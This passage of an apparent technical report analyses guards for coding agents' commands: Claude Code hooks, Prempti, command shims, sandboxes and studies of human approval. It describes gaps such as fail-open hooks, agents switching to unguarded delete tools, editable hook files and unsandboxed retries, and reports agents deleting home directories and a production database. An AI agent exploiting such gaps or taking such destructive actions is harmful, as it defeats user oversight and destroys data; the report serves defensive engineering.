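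Complete testing is the requirement that text-level guards are furthest from meeting. A tester would have to cover the shell's whole grammar and every utility the guard models, and if the guard uses a language model, testing every case is impractical. The five premises don't include complete testing because they concern only whether a decision takes effect, so a guard that met all five could still enforce a wrong decision.

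Anderson was also writing about a different danger, the "malicious user threat", according to Digital Guardian's *A Tribute to a Change Agent*. The US Air Force commissioned the study for shared computers that held both classified and unclassified information. Termaxa's developers state that their tool is for agents that make damaging mistakes, not for a malicious agent that tries to evade it. A guard against mistakes can be useful without meeting every premise, but its owner should know which ones it doesn't meet.

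### How a Claude Code hook handles a command

Claude Code's hooks are a good test of the premises, because Anthropic documents them in detail and other guards build on them. Suppose the agent requests `rm -rf "$OUT"/* && npm run build`, and the user has installed a hook for deletions. According to Anthropic, the harness handles the call in this order:

1. The model writes the tool call. Before running anything, Claude Code triggers the event `PreToolUse`.
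2. Claude Code compares the tool's name with the hook's matcher, here `Bash`. An optional filter such as `Bash(rm *)` limits the hook to lines that contain a matching command. If Claude Code can't work out which commands a line runs, it starts the hook anyway.
3. The hook receives a JSON object, a block of structured text, on its standard input. The object contains the tool's name, the full command, an identifier for the call and the current directory. If a subagent made the call, the object identifies the subagent.
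4. The hook returns its decision. To refuse, it can exit with code 2 and print a reason as an error message. It can also exit with code 0 and print a JSON object with one of four decisions: `allow`, `deny`, `ask` or `defer`. The last pauses an unattended session until the program that started it supplies an answer.
5. If several hooks match, Claude Code runs them in parallel and applies the strictest decision, in the order `deny`, `defer`, `ask`, `allow`.
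6. After a refusal, the model receives the reason and can propose something else.

A hook that exits with code 0 and prints nothing returns no decision, so the user's normal permission rules apply to the call. Claude Code updates the current directory in the hook's input when the agent changes it, so the hook doesn't have to track earlier `cd` commands.

A hook can also rewrite the call by returning an `updatedInput` field. In this example, it could change `"$OUT"/*` to `"${OUT:?}"/*`, so that bash stops with an error if the variable is empty. The main weakness of reading text is that the text doesn't show the value of `OUT`, but this rewrite makes the shell check it. Routine clean-ups that a refusal would have blocked can still run.

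The hook meets the first premise for the command in the tool call, because Claude Code waits for its decision. One exception is an `async` hook, which runs in the background and cannot block. The other is a hook that hands its check to a background process and exits, because the refusal may be printed after Claude Code has stopped reading. Anthropic advises printing the decision before starting any background work.

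### When the hook crashes or times out

By default, most hook failures let the command through. A crashed script usually exits with code 1, the conventional Unix failure code, but Claude Code treats only code 2 as a refusal. With code 1 and no valid JSON output, it shows an error notice and continues. The same happens if a mistyped path in the settings prevents the hook from starting.

A hook that hangs delays the call until the hook times out, after 600 seconds by default for hooks that run a command. Claude Code then cancels the hook and applies its ordinary permission rules to the call. Those rules may still block the call, but a user who has allowed `rm` and relies on the hook to block dangerous uses loses that protection. The online guide Agentic Software Engineering describes coding-agent hooks in general as "fail-open" for this reason.

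Since version 2.1.295, Claude Code users can add `"onFailure": "block"` to a hook so that commands are blocked when the hook fails, instead of running by default. The setting covers scripts that don't start, unexpected exit codes, timeouts, network errors and unreadable output. Anthropic suggests testing it by asking the agent to run `ls` while the hook's script is missing. Claude Code then blocks `ls`, which would run without the setting.

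Under the stricter setting, the guard refuses any call it can't read, so faults in the guard become false positives. DZone's *AI Coding Agent Guardrails* gives an example from Bob Shell, another coding agent. Markus Eisele, a developer, wrote a hook that allowed edits only in two source folders and refused the call if it couldn't find the edit's details. The input wasn't in the format he expected, so the hook blocked an edit he meant to allow. He noticed at once and corrected the script. If the hook had let unreadable calls through, the same mistake would have disabled his check without any visible sign.

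### Tools the hook doesn't cover

Eisele had already found a larger gap. He had attached his hook to the tool `write_file`, but the agent made its two edits with `apply_diff`. The edits were correct and the tests passed, so he noticed the problem only when he read the list of tool calls and saw that neither edit had gone through the hook. He then extended the matcher to four editing tools, but it still didn't cover shell commands, which can also change files.

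Claude Code has similar gaps. A hook for `Bash` doesn't run for the PowerShell tool, and it never runs on Windows machines without Git Bash, because the Bash tool isn't available there. Anthropic recommends the matcher `Bash|PowerShell` for hooks that check shell commands. Claude Code can also start shell commands with its Monitor tool. Hooks for `Bash` have covered those commands only since version 2.1.314, and they can refuse the commands but not rewrite them.

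A guard attached to every shell tool can still miss file deletions. In a live test with Cursor, Termaxa's developers saw the agent switch to its built-in delete tool and remove files without Termaxa receiving a command. Protecting files therefore requires attaching the guard to the agent's editing and deletion tools as well.

Claude Code has another hook, `FileChanged`, that runs when a chosen file changes on disk, whichever program changed it. It catches changes that a tool-call hook missed, but it runs after the change and so cannot block it.

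### Changes after approval, and changes to the guard

Rewriting a command makes it harder to guarantee that the approved version is the one that runs. Claude Code runs matching hooks in parallel, so a hook that checks commands may not receive the version another hook has rewritten. An owner who wants both should put them in one script, with the check last.

In auto mode, where a classifier reviews calls in place of the user, a hook may rewrite a command after the classifier has approved it. Claude Code can therefore deny the rewritten call. The model can then submit the rewritten command for review, and if it repeats that command exactly, Claude Code ignores any further rewrite and runs the reviewed text. Anthropic lists exceptions. For example, in an interactive terminal session connected directly to Anthropic's servers, a command hook in the user's settings can normally rewrite a Bash call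 without this denial.

Whether the agent can alter the guard depends on who installed it. A project's hook scripts usually sit in a folder inside the project, and Claude Code normally picks up edits to the hook settings while it runs. An agent that may edit those files could weaken the guard by accident, for example while tidying up old scripts. An administrator can instead define hooks in managed settings, which user and project settings cannot turn off. This protects the entry that calls the script, but the script must also be stored where the agent's account has no write permission.

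### Prempti

Many security teams already use Falco, an open-source monitor that checks server events against a set of rules. Prempti, an experimental project from Falco's developers, applies the same kind of rule to an agent's tool calls. In May 2026, CNCF, the foundation that hosts Falco, said that Prempti supported Claude Code and that Codex support was planned.

According to Grasso's *Introducing Prempti*, a hook runs before each tool call and passes the call to a small program, which sends it to Falco over a local connection. Falco evaluates the call and returns `allow`, `deny` or `ask`. If Falco returns `deny`, the agent receives an explanation written for a language model. Prempti enforces these decisions in guardrails mode, the default. Grasso recommends starting in monitor mode, which only logs them.

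A published rule shows why a trial period helps. It blocks commands that pass text to a shell, as some installers do to run a script from the internet. The rule searches the Bash tool's command for `| sh`, among other strings, but `| sh` also occurs in `cat release.tar.gz | shasum`, which only calculates a checksum. If the owner uses the rule as printed, monitor mode would reveal this false positive before it interrupted anyone.

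Prempti's default rules also cover file tools, so they can block an edit to a password file as well as a shell command that reads it. Other rules check for attempts to change hooks or turn off the agent's sandbox. These rules make tampering harder, but they too check only tool calls. Grasso notes that if an agent compiles a program and runs it, Falco receives the two commands but no information about what the program does.

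Prempti runs under the user's own account and keeps custom rules in the user's home directory, according to Falco's *Guardrails and Observability for AI Coding Agents*. An agent normally uses the same account, so the operating system doesn't protect the rules from the agent. After adding a rule, the owner restarts the Prempti service. Falco provides a health check that sends an artificial event through the whole system, but its description of Prempti doesn't specify what happens to tool calls while the service is down. An owner can find out by stopping the service and asking the agent to run a harmless command that the rules prohibit.

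### Command shims

A command shim is a small program with the same name as a real one. The owner puts it in a folder that comes first in the search path, the list of folders where the shell looks for programs. When a command calls `rm`, the shell finds the shim, which checks the arguments and either runs the real `rm` or blocks the call.

The shim runs after the shell has filled in variables and wildcards, so for `rm -rf "$OUT"/*` it receives the actual paths to delete. It can refuse the command when `OUT` is empty and allow routine runs. It also works when a script calls `rm`, provided the script uses the same search path.

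A crash in the shim normally stops the command, because the shim is what starts the real program. But if someone deletes the shim, the shell continues along the search path and finds the real `rm`, so the owner should keep the shim in a folder that the agent cannot change.

In Claude Code, a session-start hook can add the shim's folder to the search path by writing a line to a special file. Claude Code runs that file's contents before each Bash command. In principle, the same file could install bash's DEBUG trap. PowerShell commands need a separate arrangement because Claude Code copies only simple variable assignments from the file into PowerShell. If any line is more complicated, such as one that adds a folder to the existing search path, PowerShell commands receive none of the variables.

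Each utility needs its own shim, and a shim covers only programs that the shell looks up by name. Many scripts delete files with their language's own functions, without running `rm`. The script in the September 2026 accident seems to have been one of these, so a shim for `rm` would not have stopped it.

Termaxa has a related command, `termaxa run`, which the user or agent puts in front of another command. In the documented example, that command is a forced `git push`. Termaxa lists the commit that the server would lose, asks for approval, saves the old state in a backup branch and then runs the push. Unlike a shim, this wrapper has no effect if the agent leaves out `termaxa run`.

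### Interventions at each observation point

The table below covers the four points where a guard reads text. "Enforceable" means a guard there can carry out the intervention on every command it reads, provided the guard blocks commands when it fails and the agent cannot alter it. "Best-effort" means success also depends on timing, reconstructing the command, or help from another program.

| Intervention | Tool call | Bytes sent to the terminal | Bytes written back | Hook inside the shell |
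|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | Enforceable | Best-effort; edited lines need reconstruction | Best-effort; only displayed text | Enforceable |
| Warn before the start | Enforceable | Best-effort | Best-effort; often late | Enforceable |
| Ask | Enforceable | Best-effort; the guard holds back Enter | Impossible | Best-effort; needs a terminal where someone can answer |
| Refuse | Enforceable | Best-effort; the guard may have the wrong line | Impossible | Enforceable, except with zsh's `preexec` |
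| Rewrite | Enforceable | Best-effort | Impossible | Enforceable at the Enter key in zsh and PowerShell |
| Interrupt | Impossible; nothing is running yet | Best-effort | Best-effort, if the guard also controls the input | Impossible; the shell is waiting for the command |
| End the session | Enforceable for later commands | Best-effort | Best-effort | Best-effort; the harness can start another shell |
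| Restore | Best-effort | Best-effort | Best-effort, from an earlier snapshot | Best-effort |

A guard at the tool call is best placed to enforce anything that must happen before a command starts. It can also end the session, since a Claude Code hook can return an instruction that stops the agent, though background commands the agent has already started may continue. To interrupt a running command, a guard must be able to send keys to the terminal or kill the process, and even then the program may ignore control-C or finish first.

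### The cost of a two-second delay

The script from September 2026 shows how much damage can occur before an interruption. According to TechRadar, it removed 55,550 files in 103 seconds. The average rate was

55,550 ÷ 103 ≈ 539 files per second.

If a guard needs *t* seconds to detect the deletion and stop the process, the expected loss is about 539 × *t* files.

| Time until the script stops | Files removed |
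|---|---|
| 0.5 seconds | About 270 |
| 2 seconds | About 1,080 |
| 10 seconds | About 5,400 |
| 60 seconds | About 32,400 |

Ten seconds is a fast reaction for a person who has to notice a warning, read it and find the right window. The last row matches the limit that OpenDev sets for commands that print nothing. To keep the loss below 100 files, a guard would have to stop the script within 0.19 seconds.

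These figures assume a constant rate, but the script's real speed probably varied. It was also supposed to delete 7,332 of the files, and the published accounts don't give the order in which it deleted them all. An early interruption could have saved every live file if the script reached those 7,332 first, but nearly everything in the table would have been a real loss if it began with the live files.

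An automatic rule can react much faster than a person. AgentGuard's file watcher triggers when three files are deleted within 20 seconds, and at 539 files per second the third deletion comes within about six milliseconds. Most of the delay would then come from reporting the event and killing the process. But a guard fast enough to limit the damage would also interrupt ordinary work, such as a normal clean-up of the old copy, which deletes thousands of files at the same speed.

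Tom's Hardware reports that Sebastien Guillemot, whose agent deleted his home directory in August 2026, stopped the process too late. Some actions can't be usefully interrupted at all, because stopping the local program doesn't cancel a request that has already left the user's computer. HotHardware's *Claude AI Agent Confesses to Wiping a Company's Entire Database* describes how an agent in Cursor deleted the production database of PocketOS, a software company, with a single request to its hosting provider. The deletion took nine seconds on the provider's machines.

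### What restoring can recover

A guard can restore files only from a snapshot, a copy made before the damage. Termaxa makes one just before certain destructive commands. It copies the files before an `rm`, saves the old commits in a branch before a forced push, and runs PostgreSQL's export program before a table is deleted. These backups depend on reading the command correctly. Termaxa copies files only when the command is literally `rm`, so it can't restore files that a script deletes in another way.

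The copy also has to be somewhere the command can't reach. Termaxa keeps its backups in a folder in the user's home directory, which protects them from Git operations in the project but not from a command that deletes the home directory. Infobae's *Un agente de IA de Claude borra miles de archivos en segundos* (2026) notes that a local Git repository isn't an independent backup either. The September script destroyed both the working files and Git's stored file contents. In the PocketOS case, the request to the provider deleted the volume backups along with the database.

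Without a snapshot, users may try recovery software, which looks for deleted data that is still on the disk. This works less often on modern solid-state drives because the system can tell the drive which blocks a deleted file has freed, and the drive may then erase them. The CyberSec Guru describes one loss in which this happened within the four minutes that an agent's deletion script was running.

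Restoring a database can also erase valid changes, because other people keep writing to it. Suppose a guard exports a shop's database at 10:00, an agent's command damages it at 10:05, and the owner restores the export at 11:00. The restored database lacks the orders that customers placed during that hour. Recovering them requires a log of individual changes, which the database has to keep from the start. A text-level guard may also miss the write if the agent runs a program that opens its own database connection.

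Restoring a computer to an earlier state cannot recall data that has already left it. If a command sends a password to an outside server, the owner can replace the password, but a leaked customer list cannot be made private again. Restoring also cannot undo a sent email, a published software package or a payment. A guard has to ask for approval or refuse before a command with any of these effects starts.

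Restoring a snapshot can also remove good work. If the agent made 20 useful edits after the snapshot and then deleted one folder, restoring the whole project loses those edits. A list of changed files allows a more selective repair. Claude Code can record which files a Bash command changed in a Git repository, but the list leaves out files that Git ignores. Anthropic describes the list as best-effort and advises against using it to enforce a policy.

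### False confidence and honest mistakes

Critics of best-effort guards can argue that a weak guard is worse than none. A user who trusts it may give an agent more access, stop making backups or approve commands with less care. If the guard then misses a command, the loss can be larger than it would have been without the guard. Eisele had this kind of misplaced trust in his first hook, which he believed was checking edits it never received.

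Termaxa's developers concede part of the argument in their documentation: "Hooks advise; they don't enforce." They reply that current agents usually respect a refusal and propose an alternative. A guard is therefore useful against an agent that has made a mistake, because the agent has no reason to look for another way to do the damage. A refusal with a short explanation would probably have stopped the agent in Docker's account that ran `rm -rf ~` to remove a stray folder. Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI likewise called Codex's deletions of home directories an "honest mistake" in a statement that Willison quotes.

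This reply is convincing for mistakes that are visible in a command's text, as long as the guard is running. It doesn't help with the September script, whose command would have looked harmless. It also doesn't resolve the worry about users' habits. That would require comparing how much access people grant and how often they make backups with and without a guard, and the makers of Termaxa and Prempti offer no such figures.

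The Codex deletions mostly happened without a sandbox or automatic review, which suggests that keeping those protections on is the habit that matters most. A text-level guard added to them can reduce accidents, and its only drawback is false positives. If users turn the protections off because they have the guard, it has to stop every dangerous command by itself. Owners can avoid some misplaced trust by testing the guard with a command it should refuse, such as deleting an empty test folder, after every update and once through each tool the agent can use.

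## How reliably people review commands

A guard at the tool call can hold a command until a person approves or rejects it, but the person may approve a harmful command. This is a false negative, just as it is when a classifier lets a harmful command through. Several studies from 2026 measure how often people make this mistake.

### Approval rates and allow rules

Claude Code users approve 97 per cent of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). They reject 39 per cent of the plans the agent presents for approval. Anthropic takes the high approval rate for permission prompts as a sign that many people click through them by reflex.

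The approval rate alone can't establish this. If one command in 1,000 is harmful, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9 per cent. The comparison with plans is also imprecise, because a user may reject a plan to get a different design. But the comparison does show that people who readily approve single commands will reject some other requests.

Many users have also reduced the number of prompts they see. In June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active command-line users had created a Bash allow rule by hand, and the share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Anthropic also reports that 5 per cent allow any shell command and another 43 per cent allow an interpreter such as Python or Node, but it doesn't specify whether these are shares of all active users or of those with a rule. A rule that allows Python allows any Python program, so in practice it permits almost anything.

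62 per cent of users have turned prompts off at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for a Bash command. A quarter of interactive sessions start with prompts off, so nobody reviews commands in those sessions before they run.

### A dangerous command among ordinary ones

To measure how well people review commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to do coding work in an environment set up for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so the dangerous command did not run even if the tester approved it.

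The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6 per cent. Claude Code's auto mode classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent. Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a person approved, and that people refused 6 that the classifier allowed. The remaining counts follow by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
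| Person refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Adding these reviewers to the classifier would therefore have stopped 943 commands instead of 937, but all 1,053 people would have had to answer every prompt in their sessions.

People stopped six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed. If they had refused these commands at their overall rate of 13.6 per cent, they would have stopped about 16. The commands that the classifier missed may also have been harder for people to recognise.

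Testers refused about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people. Anthropic doesn't explain how the vendor chose when to swap in the dangerous command. If people who click quickly were more likely to reach 50 prompts, their habits would explain part of the fall and fatigue would explain the rest.

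### How far the 13.6 per cent carries over

Anthropic was studying its own product and published the result while making the classifier the default for most individual and team plans. Its article doesn't list the dangerous commands or report how many harmless ones the testers refused. Willison (2026) accepts that the classifier is better than constant approval requests, but points out that it would still have let through 11 per cent of the harmful actions.

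The testers could have been less careful than ordinary users because they weren't working in their own codebases and had no files of their own to lose. It's also unclear how much they knew about shells, because the article's text calls them professional testers, while the chart caption that Willison quotes calls them developers. But people who know they are being evaluated may take more care than usual, and Anthropic chose commands that were meant to be obviously dangerous. The deletion script of September 2026 would have been much harder to recognise as dangerous from its prompt.

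These uncertainties make 13.6 per cent a poor estimate for any particular team, but they are less likely to explain the whole gap between 143 and 937.

scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* reports very different figures from a browser game in which players approve or deny an agent's commands against the clock. Over 40,000 plays and about 409,000 decisions, the average player missed one threat in three, but the miss rate for obviously destructive commands was only 11.7 per cent. Players were warned about threats, which made up about 34 per cent of the commands they saw, whereas Anthropic's testers had no warning and met one dangerous command in a whole session. People can evidently recognise many dangerous commands when they are looking for them.

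That vigilance also led players to block safe commands, such as the routine clean-up `rm -rf dist/`, which they blocked 45 per cent of the time. Only 20.8 per cent of players caught every threat while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands. The threat they missed most often was `npm run analyze`, which 64.7 per cent approved even though the agent's log, just above the prompt, showed that the script sent data to an outside address. The game's developer notes that the game isn't an academic study and that threats are far rarer in practice.

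Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested people from outside the software industry on a simulated day of errands. The agent proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task, such as buying an airport lounge pass. The 34 participants who decided on every action approved 96 of the 238 unrequested actions (40.3 per cent). Some of these actions were mild, such as calling the airport to confirm a flight, which 30 participants allowed, but 12 let the agent permanently delete an old work timesheet.

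| Study | Decisions counted | Share refused | How common they were |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Clearly dangerous shell commands | 13.6% | One prompt per session |
| scalex.dev | Threats in a game | About two thirds | About 34% of commands |
| Yan | Actions beyond the assigned task | 59.6% | 7 of 18 actions |

The low rate comes from the study where harmful requests were rarest. Harmful requests are also rare in ordinary work. The studies also differ in their participants, tasks and warnings, so the table can't show how much of the difference in rates comes from rarity.

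Yan's results also suggest that fewer prompts don't necessarily lead to better decisions. Another 35 participants first set standing rules for four kinds of action, which cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Overall, this group's blocking rate was about 20 percentage points lower than that of participants who decided on every action. Yan recruited some of the group later, without random assignment, so the comparison is weaker than one from a full experiment.

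### Flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026. It used sessions that its safety pipeline had flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm and how explicitly the user had requested the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, occurred in 6.3 per cent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode.

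These are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on what the pipeline flags. Suppose each mode has 10,000 sessions, of which 10 contain serious unrequested harm. If the pipeline flags 159 manual sessions and 417 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the results are

10 ÷ 159 ≈ 6.3 per cent and 10 ÷ 417 ≈ 2.4 per cent,

although the two modes are equally safe. Such a difference could arise if the pipeline also flags attempts that the classifier blocked. Anthropic doesn't report the number of flagged sessions or the rate of flagging in each mode.

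Users also choose their mode. Someone working on a production system may prefer manual approval because mistakes there are serious, which would raise the harm in manual sessions for reasons unrelated to review. The field data are consistent with the controlled study, but they are much weaker evidence that the classifier prevents more harm.

### Approval fatigue in developers' own accounts

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls it "approval fatigue" when people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Independent surveys suggest that developers recognise this in themselves. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and then surveyed others, 107 of whom answered questions about permissions. Of these, 47.7 per cent said they read requests carefully, 33.6 per cent said they skim them and 20.6 per cent said they approve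 by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that clicking something every ten seconds defeats the point of working faster.

People who review an agent's code carefully don't necessarily review its commands as carefully. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval* and found that 64 per cent often approve at least one type of agent action without close review. The figure was 61 per cent among those who carefully review most or all of the agent's code. Reviewing the code may not reveal that a command deleted files outside the project.

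Developers who knew about the risks weren't more careful either. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70 per cent often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43 per cent of the others. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. This gives little support to relying on warnings alone, though it doesn't show that warnings make people careless.

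*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) used records of actual decisions, rather than self-reports, to follow 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes proposed by agents. The approval rate rose from 30.1 per cent in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8 per cent in the later half. Comments on specific lines fell by 22 per cent between the first and last tenth of their reviews. Approval of human developers' changes in the same projects fell over the period, so the reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general. Yu and colleagues can't rule out that the agents' code improved. Reviewing a code change also takes longer than answering a command prompt, so the results may not carry over to commands.

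### Prompts that give people something to check

Some bad approvals come from the prompt itself. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) analysed 290 public reports of agents misusing files and judged that user review had contributed to 105. In 80 of these, users had let the agent run without prompts, and in 31 the prompt didn't give them enough information (some reports involved both). The collection can't show how often prompts worked, since people rarely report accidents they prevented.

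According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in current products show a raw command on a single line. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks Codex to replace a word in a file. The prompt shows a dense line of shell code that checks for the file, edits it and searches the result. It also includes an option to stop asking for approval of `sed -i`, which edits files in place. A user who wants one word changed might accept that option without realising that it covers later edits to other files.

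Zhong and colleagues propose holding an agent's file changes in a separate layer so that the user can review the complete list before any changes reach the real files. The system would interrupt the user only for sensitive accesses, such as reading a private key. Wu and colleagues' survey gives some indirect support for showing users the changes. Developers who inspect diffs (the lines an agent has changed) were less likely to approve destructive or privileged commands without close review. But developers who are already careful may also be more likely to inspect diffs.

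*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) assigns 80 volunteers to four approval interfaces, a design that can separate the effect of the display from the habits of its users. Two of the interfaces contain the same facts, but one lists earlier actions by time and the other links them to show their combined consequences. With only 20 people per interface, the study is better suited to finding large differences than small ones.

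### Review of high-stakes changes

Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65 per cent of developers wanted the agent to check in before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code.

In Anthropic's study, the classifier allowed about one in nine of the dangerous commands. An owner may accept that risk for a project with a recent backup, but not for a customer database. A person may also know facts that aren't in the command or the conversation, for example that last night's backup failed or that customers still use a server labelled "old".

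How much a reviewer adds to the classifier depends on how attentive the reviewer is. If the reviewer refuses a share *r* of the commands that the classifier missed, the two together stop 937 + 116*r* of the 1,053 commands. The testers refused about 5 per cent of the missed commands, which brings the total to 943. A reviewer who refused half would bring it to 995, or 94.5 per cent.

Survey results are mixed on whether high stakes alone make people review commands more carefully. Salerno and colleagues found that 76.6 per cent of respondents said they check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully. But Wu and colleagues found that, for six of seven action types, developers of safety-critical systems reported approving actions without close review more often than other developers did. Both results are self-reported, and they can both be true if developers of safety-critical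 systems are less careful overall but still take more care over deletions.

A prompt for a high-stakes command should therefore differ from the ones a user dismisses all day. It should name the affected system, show what will change and say whether the change can be undone. Salerno and colleagues recommend making reversibility clearer. They also advise against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference, since the user may only be tired. Finally, they suggest letting users reject an entire approach, so that refusing one command doesn't bring a string of similar requests.

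The owner also has to decide which commands get this review. In auto mode, Claude Code applies the user's permission rules before the classifier, except for very broad allow rules, so a rule that requires approval for deployment commands can stay in place. The rule works only if the command's text shows that it is a deployment. For the most serious changes, the owner can withhold the production password from the agent and have a person run the command. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees prefers to handle deletions himself. He asks the agent to explain a proposed deletion and, if the reason is good, carries it out.

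## Limits enforced on processes instead of text

An agent that doesn't have the production password can't log in to the production server, however it words the command. Operating systems can set similar limits on files and network connections. The kernel applies these limits to a process and every process it starts, so they also hold for scripts and compiled programs whose actions don't appear in the command's text.

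A harness can check a tool call before it runs, but it can't track what happens after another program takes over. According to NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, this makes checks in the application insufficient. Anthropic makes the same distinction in Claude Code, where the harness decides permissions from the command string before the command runs, while the operating system enforces the sandbox on the running process, "even if an allowed command does more than its name suggests".

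### One write outside the project

Suppose a user keeps a project in `/home/ana/shop` and has an allow rule for `npm run report`. The script that command runs should save a report in the project, but a wrong relative path makes it overwrite `/home/ana/notes/summary.md`.

| Step | Text rule only | Sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| The harness receives `npm run report` | The allow rule matches, so the command runs | The harness starts the command inside the sandbox |
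| `npm` starts the script | The guard receives no new text | The script inherits the sandbox's limits |
| The script opens `summary.md` for writing | The kernel checks the user's own permissions and allows it | The kernel refuses, because the file is outside the writable folders |
| The script ends | The old notes are gone, and the exit code may be zero | The notes are intact, and the script has received an error |

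On Linux the error normally reads "Read-only file system", and on macOS "Operation not permitted". Neither message shows that the script had the wrong path, so the agent may conclude that the sandbox is the problem.

In Claude Code, the agent can then ask to rerun the failed command outside the sandbox. With manual approval, the user normally gets a prompt labelled "unsandboxed", and in auto mode the classifier reviews the command. But an allow rule that matches the command also approves the retry. In this example, the rule for `npm run report` would let the script overwrite the notes on the retry without a prompt. The user can add a rule that always asks before an unsandboxed retry, or turn these retries off by setting `allowUnsandboxedCommands` to false.

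### Checking and recording program starts

Some tools act when one program starts another, which is a middle ground between checking a command's text and running it in a full sandbox. Sudo has two options for this, both off by default. `log_subcmds` logs the programs that a command starts, while `intercept` also checks each program against sudo's rules and can refuse to start it.

Sudo applies these options only to commands that run through it. An administrator could use them for a coding agent by having sudo start the whole harness under a separate account. Sudo would then receive the actual paths for a command such as `rm`, as a command shim does, but wouldn't need a separate program for each utility.

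The check still ends when the program starts, so sudo, like a shim, doesn't check deletions that a script makes with its language's own functions. Interception improves the text that a rule checks, but it doesn't limit what an approved program does.

eBPF, a facility of the Linux kernel, can record more. It lets an administrator load small programs into the kernel, which checks them before accepting them. Each one attaches to a kind of event, such as a program start, a file opening or a network connection, and passes the details to a recorder. Teleport's optional second recorder works this way, and Falco can use the same facility to monitor servers.

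If an agent ran `npm run report`, an eBPF recorder could log `npm`, the script's interpreter and the opening of `summary.md` for writing. An investigator would learn which process damaged the notes and when, even if nothing appeared on the terminal. The recorder wouldn't prevent the damage, because ordinary tracing reports an event without stopping it. Recent kernels also allow eBPF programs to block some actions, but a tool has to be built to do this.

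An administrator also has to choose what to record. If a script like the one from September 2026 ran on Linux, a log of program starts might show a single event, while a log of file deletions would show one for every deleted file. But routine work, such as installing a project's dependencies, can also write thousands of files, so a complete log of file events is long, and alarms based on it need careful rules.

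### How sandboxes restrict a process

On macOS, coding agents generally use Seatbelt, Apple's built-in sandbox. The harness starts a command with a profile that lists which files and network connections the command may use, and the kernel refuses the rest.

A harness on Linux can combine several mechanisms. According to *Codex CLI Security Model* (Vaughan, 2026), bubblewrap isolates the process's view of the file system, Landlock controls access to files, and seccomp filters system calls, the requests that programs make to the kernel. Bubblewrap can make the project writable and everything else read-only, or leave a folder out of the process's view so that the process can't open it.

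Landlock works inside the kernel and needs no administrator rights. OpenOxide's *Platform Isolation* describes it as Codex's backup for machines where bubblewrap is unavailable. On kernels older than 5.13, which lack Landlock, that backup silently gives less protection instead of stopping the agent. One condition for enforcement is that nothing runs when the guard breaks. Text-level guards often fail this condition, and a sandbox can fail it too.

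With all these methods, the agent's commands share a kernel with the user's other programs, so a flaw in that kernel could expose the rest of the machine. A small virtual machine, or micro-VM, has its own kernel. NVIDIA recommends this kind of separation where possible.

| Mechanism | What it records | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Sudo's `log_subcmds` | Program starts under sudo | Nothing |
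| Sudo's `intercept` | Program starts under sudo | Program starts that sudo's rules don't permit |
| eBPF recorder | The kernel events its owner selects | Nothing, unless it also has a blocking function |
| Seatbelt | Refused accesses, if logging is on | File and network access outside the profile |
| Landlock | Refused accesses, on recent kernels | File access outside its rules |
| Bubblewrap | Nothing by itself | Access to files and networks outside the view it builds |
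| Micro-VM | Nothing by itself | Direct access to the host, apart from what the owner shares |

A sandbox leaves little evidence of the actions it permits, so an owner who wants to reconstruct an accident inside the project also needs a tool that records those actions.

### NVIDIA's required controls

NVIDIA's AI Red Team, which looks for weaknesses in AI systems, considers three controls mandatory for coding agents:

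- **Network:** block connections except to known destinations.
- **Files:** block writes outside the workspace, the folder where the agent is supposed to work.
- **Configuration:** block writes to the agent's configuration files and extensions, wherever they are.

The team focuses on hostile instructions, such as text planted in a repository to mislead the agent, but the file control would contain an honest mistake equally well, as in the example with the notes.

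NVIDIA's control on configuration files is unusually strict. NVIDIA doesn't want the editor to offer an approval button for changes to these files, and expects the user to edit them by hand. Hooks and similar extensions often run outside the sandbox, so changing them can affect more than the project. For other exceptions, such as a new network connection, NVIDIA wants a separate approval each time.

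Further recommendations include blocking reads outside the workspace, keeping secrets away from the agent, and sandboxing the whole editor, including its hooks and helper programs. In NVIDIA's view, operating-system limits should make lists of allowed and forbidden commands redundant, though the lists may help if the sandbox is misconfigured. This is persuasive for damage outside the workspace, but a sandbox permits nearly every write inside it, so a guard that checks the text of commands may be the only protection against a deletion there.

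### Defaults in Claude Code, Codex and Cursor

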